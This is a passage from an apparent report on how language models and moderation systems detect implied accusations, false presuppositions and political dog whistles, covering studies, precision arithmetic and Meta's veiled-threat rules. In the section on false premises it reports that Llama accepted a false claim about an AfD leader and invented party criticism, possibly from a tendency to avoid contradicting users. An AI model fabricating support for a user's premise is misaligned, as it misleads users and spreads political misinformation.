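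According to *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), some leading models approach human performance on selected tests of implicature, while smaller ones often take remarks literally. The results from telephone conversations suggest that natural speech remains harder for models than invented examples. Political speech is also natural speech, and it often depends on local knowledge. None of these studies tested a leading model on political implicatures, and companies have since released stronger models.

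A current frontier model could probably state what the contracts message implies easily, because the sarcasm and the family tie point so clearly to one accusation. It might do worse on Debora Serracchiani's remark that a plan was sitting in the regional government's drawers, unless it knew which party ran the region and when she was speaking. Paci and colleagues suggest giving models this kind of information. It would be easy to find for famous politicians, but a company moderating thousands of local races would have to find it for each one.

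### Accepting a false premise

A model can also understand a presupposition and not challenge it. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, asked three models 1,104 questions in German that each presupposed a party leader had done something at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the AfD had resented Tino Chrupalla's language course at a conference of the CDU. Chrupalla co-leads the AfD, a right-wing party, and had held no such course. Llama answered that the AfD did resent it, and invented criticism from party members.

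| Model | Rejected the false premise | Accepted it | Unclear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 92% | 6% |

The test measured how models answer questions, not how they classify them. A model might accept a premise because it failed to detect it, lacked the facts to dispute it or tends to avoid contradicting users. The models are also old, and the difference between GPT-4o and Mistral suggests that more capable models would now reject most of these premises.

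The effect of plausibility is likely to last longer. GPT-4o rejected 94% of false premises about unlikely activities such as karaoke, but only 74% of those about ordinary ones such as giving a speech. It rejected 91% when the question paired the AfD with the far-left party Die Linke, and 70% when it paired Die Linke with the centre-left SPD. Sieker and colleagues chose falsehoods that people would be expected to reject at once. A competent smear is more like the premises about ordinary activities, because its author picks a claim that voters will find easy to believe.

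"How many more contracts will Vale steer to family?" would be even harder to catch, because a model has no general knowledge that could contradict it. A chatbot should answer that it has no evidence of Vale steering any. A classifier asked only whether the question contains a false statement could correctly answer "no", since the question states nothing. To catch the accusation, the developer would have to instruct the classifier to list what the message assumes, starting with "Vale has already steered contracts to family", and to treat each assumption as a claim that needs checking.

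## Whether classifiers recognise dog whistles

Nothing about the leaflet saying that Vale "answers to cosmopolitan donors" looks odd, so a model can't work out the hidden meaning the way it can with "Funny how that works". It has to know the code already or find evidence of it outside the leaflet. Research on detecting dog whistles covers three different tasks:

- **Decoding:** given the word "cosmopolitan", say what it means to the people who use it as a code.
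- **Telling uses apart:** given a sentence containing the word, decide whether its author is using the code.
- **Discovery:** given a large collection of posts, find coded terms that nobody has listed.

A model that can decode a dog whistle may still be unable to tell whether a particular writer intends the coded meaning, or to spot a new dog whistle. It may decode "cosmopolitan" because its training data included articles about the word's history, but those articles don't show whether the writer of a particular leaflet meant Jews or just rich people. Even a model that could always tell what the writer meant would need someone to point out which word to examine. If antisemites shortened the word to "cosmos", an example from Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, nothing would prompt the model to examine it.

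### Decoding a known term

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, that later studies have relied on. They tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3, now long out of date, could explain the terms. When they asked only what a term meant, 8.5% of the answers included the hidden meaning. This rose to 54.3% when the prompt defined dog whistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant. For 80% of the terms, at least one of 12 prompts produced the right meaning, so GPT-3 could often give the hidden meaning but didn't reliably do so unless the prompt asked for it. A classifier prompted only to check whether a leaflet breaks the election rules might miss hidden meanings in the same way.

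The word "secretly" also reveals that the term has a hidden meaning. Every term in the test was a real dog whistle, so the 54.3% doesn't measure how often GPT-3 would invent a hidden meaning for an ordinary phrase such as "bicycle lanes".

When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for examples of dog whistles, it produced 69% of the glossary's formal terms, the kind politicians use, but only 13% of its internet slang. They suggest that the model may have memorised articles that exposed particular terms. If so, models learn a code mainly after journalists or researchers have written about it.

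They also tested Perspective API, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is. They filled 237 hateful sentence templates with slurs, ordinary group names such as "Jewish", or dog whistles. Sentences with dog whistles got the lowest toxicity scores on average. Those with slurs scored lower than those with ordinary group names, perhaps because the tool didn't recognise some slurs as referring to people.

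Perspective is working more or less as designed when it gives dog whistles low scores. It estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, and most readers don't notice a dog whistle. A classifier trained on typical readers' reactions will learn to miss what they miss. To catch the leaflet, a company would need labels from people who recognise the coded language.

Language models define a term much more accurately when they see examples of it in use. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied the vocabulary of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic one. Llama 3.3, a 2024 model from Meta, defined terms from each forum, and experts graded the answers. Its definitions of Incels terms were correct 44.7% of the time with no context, and 90.3% of the time with full instructions and ten posts containing the term.

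For Stormfront, ten posts brought the figure to only 73.5%, probably because the forum uses more acronyms and symbols, whose meaning is hard to guess from context. Examples can also mislead the model. "Apache" is a transphobic meme on these forums, but all ten posts the model received for it were about helicopters.

Many of the forum terms are also easier than "cosmopolitan" in one respect. Anyone can see that "looksmaxx" is slang and look it up.

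### Telling coded from innocent uses

Most uses of most dog whistles are innocent, so a classifier that knows only the list will mostly flag the wrong people. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, used GPT-4 to separate the two and build a collection of 16,550 coded examples:

1. They searched Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress for terms from the 2023 glossary and found about 7 million matches.
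2. They took a random sample of about 100,000.
3. They gave GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and a set of passages containing it, and asked which passages used the code.
4. They asked three times and kept only the passages that GPT-4 labelled as coded every time.

They then checked 400 of the examples by hand and found that 85.3% were coded in the way the glossary described. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 14,000 of the 100,000 matches were coded, so a word list that flagged every match would have had a precision of at least 14%. The true precision could be much higher, because requiring three identical answers made GPT-4 miss more coded uses.

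Some of the errors involved terms used as code for a different target. The glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but some Reddit users meant liberals. Most of the other errors involved people who referred to the code without endorsing it. In 2001, for example, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that the United States might turn "its terrorist campaign into a war against Islam". GPT-4 connected "terrorist" with hostility to Muslims but did not recognise that she was objecting to it. A classifier that made the same mistake would flag Barbara Lee for calling "inner city" a code word.

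GPT-4 had the term and its meaning in advance, which made the task easier. In a separate test, Kruk and colleagues gave models 100 sentences and asked whether each contained a dog whistle and, if so, which words formed it and what it meant.

| | Noticed whether one was present | Identified it | Defined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with examples | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 87% | 71% | 67% |
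| GPT-4, without examples | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Crowd workers | 67% | 49% | 47% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because a program that flagged every listed word would have scored 75%. Half of the sentences contained a dog whistle, a quarter used a listed word innocently, and a quarter contained no listed word. Beating the crowd workers doesn't prove much either, since dog whistles are meant to go unnoticed by most people. All the models in this test are out of date.

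More recent evidence comes from drug slang, which poses a similar problem. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) examines tweets containing "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand. Only 6.7% of the tweets were about the drug, so a word list had an F1 score of 0.13. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.82 and 0.97. On "smack", which can mean heroin or a blow, they scored between 0.54 and 0.86, compared with 0.01 for the best word list.

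Newer models would probably also do better than GPT-4 on political terms, but the leaflet is harder to classify than these tweets. Tweets about fentanyl and lipstick usually differ in their other words, whereas the leaflet would read the same with either meaning, so a model would need more information about who wrote it or for whom.

Recognising a coded use also doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to write one, which is what Liu and colleagues tested.

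### Finding terms that nobody has listed

Newly invented words are fairly easy to find because they aren't in existing vocabularies. *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms* (2026) describes a system that reduced 527 million Reddit posts to 1,021 candidates, of which 599 were real new words. But many political dog whistles are old words with an extra meaning, such as "cosmopolitan", and a search for unfamiliar words would miss them.

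*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) tests how well systems find both kinds. A system receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the dog whistles known to occur in it, and has to find the rest. Sasse and colleagues tried three existing methods, which look for words that appear in similar contexts to the known terms or could replace them in a sentence. They report scores below 5%, although their detailed results include one of 5.9%.

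Their own system, EarShot, finds the posts most similar in meaning to posts with known dog whistles. It then either asks a language model to list the dog whistles in those posts, or filters them with a classifier and extracts keywords. The scores below combine precision and recall, as F1 does, but give more weight to precision.

| Collection | Best existing method | EarShot |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts that all contain a dog whistle | 5.9% | 23.3% |
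| Gab, a social network popular with the far right | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Twitter | 2.5% | 4.6% |

Nearly all of the 2 to 20 point improvement that Sasse and colleagues report comes from the unrealistic Reddit collection. The published percentages for Twitter imply that EarShot's best version proposed about 20 terms and got two right, out of 136 it could have found. Another version, which asked Llama 3.1 8B directly, found 82 of the 136, but its precision was below 1%, so a reviewer would have had to read roughly 8,700 suggestions.

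The test may understate what EarShot can do, because a real dog whistle that wasn't in the glossary counted as an error. It may also overstate what EarShot can do, because the terms to find were already public and could have been in the language models' training data. EarShot did miss some newer terms, such as "jogger", a racist code from 2020. It also missed ordinary phrases such as "Federal Reserve", which antisemites sometimes use as a code but most people use to mean the central bank.

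These models were small and are now out of date. A current model would probably produce a much better list, and could read the posts behind each entry and discard the weakest suggestions. It would still face the trade-off that de Kock and colleagues found when they asked models whether a given word was typical of an extremist forum. Adding example posts helped most models catch more of the forum's vocabulary but also made them flag more ordinary words, perhaps because the prompt identified the posts' source.

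### Teaching models how people hide meanings

A developer can describe the general ways people hide meanings instead of listing terms. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues sorted these methods into 11 classes and put descriptions of them into prompts for three models. They tested the prompts on 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 45% of which contained coded language, and on 800 restaurant and business reviews in Chinese, about half of which did.

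| Model | English, no descriptions | English, with descriptions | Chinese, no descriptions | Chinese, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% |

The descriptions raised every model's accuracy, though Sonnet 4.6 gained only one point in English. The Chinese results are more convincing because other researchers had collected and labelled those reviews. Two of the four older sets of descriptions that Firoozfar and colleagues tried made GPT-5.4 less accurate on the English posts than it was with no descriptions.

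The class closest to "cosmopolitan" consists of existing expressions that a group has given a new meaning. GPT-5.4 caught 56% of the English posts in this class without the descriptions and 71% with them, but 71% was still its lowest result for any of the 11 classes. It caught 76% of posts that hid their meaning through indirect description, which works much like an implicature.

The descriptions also caused more false alarms. GPT-5.4's precision in picking out the coded words fell from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend such a system only for initial screening, partly because a coded message isn't necessarily harmful. Vulnerable people, for example, use codes to discuss sensitive subjects safely.

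Coded language can be harmless. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) studies how Chinese speakers hide complaints in Google Maps reviews. "Newspaper eat" is an English rendering of Chinese words that sound like "not tasty" when said quickly. The customers are warning other Chinese speakers without risking trouble with the owner, and there is no reason for a rule against deception to stop them.

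Wan and colleagues labelled 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded, and gave models a definition and examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1 score (0.78), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.77) and GPT-5-mini (0.74). Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.56 and 0.46. Newer versions have replaced most of these models.

However, coded reviews were far more common in this collection than they are in practice. Of 5,391 restaurant reviews that Wan and colleagues hadn't selected for codes, only 19 (0.35%) were coded. DeepSeek's published scores imply that it caught 79% of coded reviews and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. At a base rate of 0.35%, only about one in 12 flagged reviews would be coded. The real figure might be somewhat better, since some of the uncoded reviews in the collection were included because they resembled coded ones.

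### Whether changing codes defeats detection

A common objection is that detection can never catch up, because users will replace any term moderators start to catch. Exposure seems to change how people use a code. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that members of Congress who mentioned Willie Horton in 1988 were very conservative on average, but that the name soon became more common among liberals. They conclude that it stopped working as a dog whistle once critics had called the ad about Horton racist. An old list of terms therefore misses new codes and flags people who are criticising the old ones.

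But a coded term works only if supporters can learn it from how others use it, who uses it, or someone's explanation, and a detector can use the same evidence. The ten posts that helped Llama 3.3 define Incels terms are an example. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (de Kock, 2025) found that tracking who uses a word and when they use it identifies a group's vocabulary better than earlier methods did.

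Carpenter and colleagues tested the objection fairly directly. They replaced the drug terms in 80 tweets about opioids with the names of Pokémon characters, "slang" that no model could already know, and did the same with 80 tweets that weren't about opioids. On average, the four models recognised 59% of the drug tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about drugs. Political codes would probably be harder to recognise, because they can be ordinary words that fit an innocent sentence, whereas a Pokémon name stands out in a tweet about an overdose.

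People who change a code also lose part of their audience. Suppose 10,000 voters understand a term, and each time it is replaced, 60% of those who understood the previous version learn the new one. After three changes, only 2,160 of them would still understand it. That may not matter on an extremist forum, but a campaign needs votes. Wan and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in restaurant reviews, where codes hide less as they spread, but obscure ones are hard even for the intended readers to understand. Of the 184 coded expressions they found, 111 appeared only once.

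This reply shows that evidence will exist, but a company may not have it in time. If a term takes two months to show up in the data and the election is in six weeks, the detector will be too late. The audience may also learn the code from a podcast or a private group. A social network can compare thousands of public posts, but an AI company may have only a request for a leaflet about donors. Web search can help once somebody has explained a term publicly, and *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) applies this idea to new Chinese words.

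The reply also doesn't apply to dog whistles that the audience doesn't have to learn. If Khoo is right, "inner city" works through what listeners already believe about cities, so there may be no unusual pattern of use for a detector to find. Speakers also don't need to replace the phrase when critics expose it, because it remains the normal name for a place.

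## False alarms and disagreement over what a message implies

A classifier can do well in a test and still be wrong about nearly everything it flags in real use, if positives are rare there. The best detector in the Italian IMPOLS competition had a recall of about 94% and a false positive rate of about 4%. About 96% of the excerpts it flagged were true positives, but only because half of the test excerpts were positive.

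Suppose a company's classifier had the same recall and false positive rate for implied accusations against candidates, but only one message in 100 was a violation. Out of 100,000 messages, the classifier would flag 940 of the 1,000 violations and 3,960 (4%) of the 99,000 innocent messages. Only 940 of its 4,900 flags would be correct, a precision of 19%.

If one message in 1,000 were a violation, the classifier would produce 94 correct flags and 3,996 false alarms, a precision of about 2%. At one in 50,000, the rate at which Anthropic found election violations in its midterm analysis, only about one flag in 2,100 would be correct. Precision is *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate (the share of all messages that are violations), *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. For half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of one in 1,000, this classifier would have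 to flag fewer than one innocent message in 1,000.

### What a higher threshold or a second check changes

The company could raise the threshold at which the classifier flags a message. Suppose this reduced recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.5%. Or it could keep the old threshold and have a person or a slower model check every flagged message. Suppose this check confirmed 90% of the real violations and 10% of the false alarms.

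| Method | Violations caught | Precision if 1 in 100 is a violation | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 94% | 19% | 2% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 55% | 11% |
| Second check | 85% | 68% | 17% |

The second check does better on both measures and processes only about 5% of the messages. But the 10% figure is optimistic, because the innocent messages that the first classifier wrongly flags are the ones that look most like violations. If the second check confirmed 40% of these false alarms, precision would be 35% and 5%.

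The best evidence from real traffic covers hate speech in general, both stated and implied. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. No classification threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision.

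However, the classifiers ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Roughly one tweet in 22 in that group would be hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. That is far too few for automatic removal but enough to justify human review. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that Twitter could have prevented 80% of exposure to hate in English by spending about 1.3% of its annual revenue on reviewers. Their simulated reviewers started with tweets that scored high and were already attracting attention. An AI company can't copy this directly, because a draft has no audience yet and the user expects an answer within seconds.

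Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has chosen to remove less content, announcing steps in January 2025 to allow more speech. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one Facebook enforcement action in 11 was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content. But that total includes hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, so there could still have been more than 100 million wrongful removals.

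Neither figure measures what Meta missed. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals, and that Meta's proactive action against bullying and harassment had fallen by 20%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that threats against US lawmakers rose after Meta changed its rules, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta replied that hateful conduct had not become more prevalent in 2025, but that is a different category from threats.

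### When readers disagree about the meaning

All of these figures depend on knowing which messages are violations. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people re-examine a sample of the company's enforcement actions. Two people may review the same item, and if they disagree, a third breaks the tie. This method is reasonable for nudity but less so for hints. Suppose 70% of Meta's reviewers would say that the contracts message accuses Vale of corruption. If Meta chose three of them at random, there would be a 22% chance that the majority would say it doesn't, so whether removing the message counted as a mistake would depend on which reviewers were chosen.

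Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa or alpha, which is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label each of 10,000 Persian tweets. Kappa was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 for implicit hate. It was lowest, at 0.43, for hate conveyed through cultural or historical references, which was also the most common kind. Annotators often disagreed because some recognised an allusion and others didn't. About 16% of tweets with implicit hate needed discussion to settle the label, compared with 6% of those with explicit hate.

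In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), Pastor and Oostdijk studied arguments that leave out a premise or the conclusion. In one of their examples, someone refuses the COVID vaccine because they hope to have children, and the unstated premise is that vaccines cause infertility. Annotators looked for such arguments in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration, with five votes per tweet, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.52. The vote was unanimous for 69% of the tweets without a missing part, 35% of those with a missing premise and 11% of those with a missing conclusion. The contracts message leaves out its conclusion, since it states a fact and lets readers infer that Vale is corrupt.

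Only 63 tweets had a missing conclusion, so the 11% is imprecise. It may also be too high, because two of the five votes usually came from people who had already seen the other answers. Fatigue probably caused some of the disagreement, since most annotators found it excruciating to work more than two hours a day. Pastor and Oostdijk distinguish such inconsistency from real differences in what people infer. Better training and shorter shifts would reduce the inconsistency but not the real differences.

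### Whether politics and group membership matter

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, asked 34 American crowd workers to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Pairs of workers gave the same answer about hate speech 91% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.18. Most posts were obviously not hate speech, so workers could agree on nearly all of them while disagreeing about the few that might be. Alpha was 0.15 for speculation and 0.11 for satire.

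Workers further to the right labelled more posts as hate speech and slightly fewer as speculation. These effects were small, and only three of the workers were Republicans, so one person's habits could have noticeably changed the results. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Solomon and colleagues, which found that partisans agree on what hate speech to censor but don't know it. It also cites a 2023 study by Appel and colleagues, which found that partisan conflict over moderation involves more than disagreement about facts. If both are right, Democrats and Republicans might agree on the facts about the brother's contracts and still disagree about whether to remove the post.

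*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that people within the same community have different attitudes to reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. So a company can't settle what a word means by asking one member of the group it refers to.

Replacing people with language models would make the labels more consistent. In the study by Wang and colleagues, kappa for hate speech averaged 0.62 between pairs of models and 0.32 between pairs of people. But models learn from much of the same text, so they can agree because they make the same mistake. They can also take on a political slant. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested models that were told to adopt left-wing or right-wing personas. With left-wing personas, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 65% of the test posts about Democrats and 56% of those about Republicans as hate speech. With right-wing personas, the figures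 were 49% and 68%. A real moderation system is unlikely to be given a partisan persona on purpose, but the experiment shows that instructions alone can shift a model's judgments.

It seems best to count a flag as an error only if a large majority of informed readers would reject it. When readers are evenly split, the classifier isn't necessarily wrong, and the company has to decide which side to take in its rule. The company should also report results for these messages separately. Separate results would distinguish a classifier that is correct on 98% of clear cases and matches the majority on 55% of split ones from a classifier that scores 85% on both. The second makes many more mistakes on messages that readers agree about.

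### Different systems, different scores

Companies can also get different results because they use different software. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates, such as "All [group] are [insult]". The systems included moderation tools from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored each sentence for hate speech from 0 to 1. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's tool, and the gap was larger for some groups.

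| Sentences | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, about "woke people" | 0.94 (Mistral's tool) | 0.42 (OpenAI's tool) |
| Hateful, about Christians | 0.97 (Mistral's tool) | 0.59 (GPT-4o and Perspective) |
| Positive, about "alt-right members" | 0.96 (Mistral's tool) | 0.00 (GPT-4o) |

Different scores don't always lead to different decisions, because each system has its own threshold. OpenAI's tool appeared to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.63, so an average sentence about "woke people" would narrowly exceed OpenAI's threshold. In the last row, the systems do disagree. Mistral's tool seems to have treated the group's name as a sign of hate, whereas GPT-4o went by what the sentence said about the group.

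Sentences like "All [slur] are great people" divided the systems in a similar way. For racial slurs against Black people, Claude gave scores of 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's tool gave scores of 0.02 to 0.14. Fasching and Lelkes call these sentences implicit hate speech, but the slur is explicit. They acknowledge that their templates can't reproduce coded language, so the study doesn't show how much systems would differ on a phrase like "cosmopolitan donors". Newer models have also replaced most of the ones they tested.

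Two later comparisons suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from the rules. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three moderation systems on the same conversations. OpenAI's flagged 2%, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", which covers medical, legal and financial advice. Therapists routinely give advice, so the rule didn't suit these conversations.

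*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that current models usually agreed on how to label a post, and that 95–96% of their decisions stayed the same when the instructions became more or less detailed. When models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers also judged these disagreements, and for posts that one model labeled rude and another labeled safe, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. A clear shared policy can therefore make models more consistent, but people also disagree about many of the remaining cases.

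### What Meta requires before it acts on a veiled threat

Meta has one of the few public rules for deciding when an implied message violates policy. Its *Violence and incitement* policy prohibits "coded statements" in which a threat is "veiled or implicit", but only if Meta finds both a threat signal and a context signal.

| Threat signals | Context signals |
|---|---|
| The statement expresses a desire for violence in response to a grievance | Local context or expertise confirms that it could lead to imminent violence |
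| It refers to past or fictional violence in order to threaten someone | The target or their representative reports it |
| It acts as a threatening call to action | The target is a child |
| It reveals or hints at sensitive information, such as where the target lives | |

The contracts message has no threat signal, so this rule allows it no matter how damaging its implication is. If the author added "We know which way Vale walks home" and Vale reported the post, the message would have one signal of each kind.

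According to Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025), specialist teams judge veiled threats, while ordinary reviewers look only for direct threats with clear features such as a target and a method. Its example is a post saying that someone "will pay for what they have done, I know where to find you". The specialists would read the whole post and consider what Meta knows about the poster and the person threatened.

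Meta has also extended its hate speech rules to implied content. In 2020 Facebook banned images of blackface and some "more implicit forms of hate speech" (AdExchanger, 2020). Reviewers can apply a list of banned stereotypes more easily than the veiled-threat rule because they can recognise a stereotype without predicting violence, but the list won't cover new coded language.

### What the Oversight Board decided

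The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has found that Meta sometimes wrongly removes posts and sometimes wrongly leaves them up. *UK DRILL MUSIC* (2022) concerns a clip, posted on Instagram, of a track by the rapper Chinx (OS). London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review the track because of concerns about retaliatory gang violence, and Meta removed the clip as a veiled threat. The Board overturned the removal and told Meta to explain publicly that a veiled threat requires two signals. Meta's current wording is partly a response to that advice. The case shows a risk in relying on local experts, since the police may know the gangs well but have their own reasons to want a song removed.

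The Oversight Board found the opposite mistake in a case about a video directed at ethnic Serbs in Knin, a town in Croatia. Meta had found no threat, but the Board concluded that the video was meant to remind people of past conflict, with the goal of ridding the area of its small Serbian minority, and that the context the rule requires was present.

The Oversight Board's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, decided in May 2025, is the case most like the contracts message. A member of La Resistencia, a right-wing group with a record of intimidation and violence, posted a photograph of a human rights leader that had been altered, probably with AI, to show blood running down her face. The caption insinuated that non-governmental organisations were misusing foreign money and accused them of encouraging violent protests.

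Meta took the picture to mean that the woman had "blood on her hands", which would make it political criticism. The Board replied that her hands weren't visible and that the blood seemed to come from a head wound. It found a threat signal in the combination of the picture, an identifiable target and the grievances in the caption. The context signal came from reports of earlier attacks by La Resistencia and a warning from one of Meta's partner organisations. The Board decided unanimously that Meta should have removed the post.

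The Board didn't treat the insinuation about money as a violation in itself, and it stressed that people may criticise such organisations. Meta had said it couldn't determine whether the allegations were true and didn't want to impede political speech about corruption. Under this approach, an insinuation of corruption matters only when it helps turn a picture into a threat.

The Peru case also shows how a sensible rule can fail in practice. The first reviewer wasn't authorized to apply the veiled-threat rule or to pass the post to someone who was, and Meta closed the user's appeal without another review. Meta later disabled the account, but only because the user had multiple accounts under similar names. Meta told the Board that it doesn't count how many posts it reviews as possible veiled threats. The Board asked for an annual assessment covering both missed threats and wrongly removed political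 speech. Meta replied that accuracy would be difficult to measure because each decision depends on regional or historical context, but it agreed to look into the idea. There is therefore no public figure for how often Meta gets these decisions wrong.

### The free-expression objection

The earlier argument from deniability held that speakers could always escape a rule against implied messages. Defenders of free expression have the opposite worry, that nobody could escape:

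1. What a sentence implies depends on assumptions that aren't in the sentence.
2. By choosing the right assumptions, a censor can find a forbidden implication in almost anything.
3. The author can point to the words in defence, but the censor has already conceded that the words are innocent.
4. Careful wording therefore gives no protection, and cautious people will avoid the subject altogether.

The sentence "The city publishes its tenders on Fridays" could imply that Vale's allies release bad news when nobody is paying attention. The writer may only have wanted to tell builders when to check the website, but can't prove that they meant nothing more.

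Even an honest censor who uses a classifier with 2% precision will mostly stop innocent people, and may notice hints against their own side more easily. The objection is especially serious when a company wants to please a government. The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying "Antifa"* (2026) describes internal Meta documents that treat the word "antifa" as a potential violation when it appears with a "content-level threat signal". These signals include military language, pictures of weapons and references to historical violence, including "historic wars". The Intercept points out that Meta could restrict a post comparing today's antifascists with those of the Second World War. President Trump had designated antifa a domestic terrorist organisation a few months earlier, and Meta didn't say whether it had discussed the rule with his administration.

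Meta announced in March 2026 that it would remove "QAnon and Antifa content" with such signals, but didn't explain what the signals were. The main safeguard in the rule on veiled threats is that it requires evidence from outside the post. As reported, the QAnon and Antifa rule has no such requirement, so the word and the signal can both come from the post itself.

Automated filters may also flag people who criticize coded language. Someone who writes "They keep saying 'cosmopolitan donors', and we all know they mean Jews" has repeated the code and stated its hidden meaning. A word list would flag both the critic and the original author, while a classifier that looks for explicit mentions of Jews might flag only the critic. Tonneau and colleagues found that models mistake tweets that quote or mention hate for hate itself.

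A moderation system that recognises a speaker's purpose can still raise a false alarm if its rules don't take that purpose into account. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation systems on reclaimed slurs. Even systems that were reasonably good at recognising reclaimed uses tended to treat them as hateful or toxic, and one system, WildGuard, flagged every example as a harmful request.

Ignoring implied meaning can also harm free expression. In its Iran Protest Slogan case, the Oversight Board restored a post with a slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei" but that protesters commonly use to mean "down with Khamenei". A rule based only on literal meaning would punish protesters for a threat they weren't making.

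### Reasons, appeals and milder responses

The best reply to the second step of the objection is to make companies publish their reasons. A censor can read any assumption into a message, but will find it harder to defend that reading in public. Meta's interpretation of the Peruvian picture became easy to challenge once Meta had stated it, because anyone could see that the picture didn't show the woman's hands. A company that restricts the contracts message should have to state the accusation it found, name the evidence outside the text and explain why the message can't reasonably be read as a complaint about tender rules. A company that restricted the post about publishing tenders on Fridays would have no such evidence.

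This safeguard depends on someone reading the reasons critically. A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any flag, including a mistaken one. *Explain the Flag* (2026) proposes explaining why a text may be hateful instead of censoring it. But for 29% of the English texts in its evaluation, at least one annotator said the text was hate speech and at least one said it wasn't. An explanation that presents one side's view as fact would mislead the user.

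Appeals help only if somebody looks at the message again, which didn't happen in Peru. A second group of reviewers might also disagree with the first by chance. A company could reduce wrongful removals by requiring three reviewers to all agree. Suppose 20% of reviewers would misread an innocent message. If they judge independently, a majority of three would wrongly remove it about 10% of the time, but all three would do so less than 1% of the time. However, requiring unanimity also lets more violations through. If 90% of reviewers recognise an accusation, a majority of three would catch it 97% of the time and a unanimous panel only 73%. Missing those extra violations seems reasonable to avoid a wrongful ban, but excessive when the company only wants to ask a question.

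A chatbot's best response is often to ask a question. It could ask the volunteer, "Do you want to say that Vale influenced these contracts? If so, what is the evidence?" If one message in 1,000 were a violation, a chatbot using the classifier described earlier would question roughly 43 innocent users for every violator it caught. Blocking 43 people to stop one would be hard to justify, but asking them to clarify would take each of them only a few seconds. A determined violator could lie, so the chatbot would still have to decide what to do with the answer.

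A social network can't easily question an author before people see the post, but it can add information. The label "This post implies that Vale is corrupt" would spread the accusation. A note that the contracts went through open tenders, if they did, would correct the false impression without accusing the author of anything. The network could add this note without deciding what the author meant, though it would have to check the tenders first.

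Tonneau and colleagues suggest showing hateful posts to fewer people instead of removing them. This is milder in one sense, since the post stays up. But if the company does it secretly, the author never learns there is a decision to appeal, so a visible note is usually fairer for implied messages.

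## Evidence from patterns across messages and accounts

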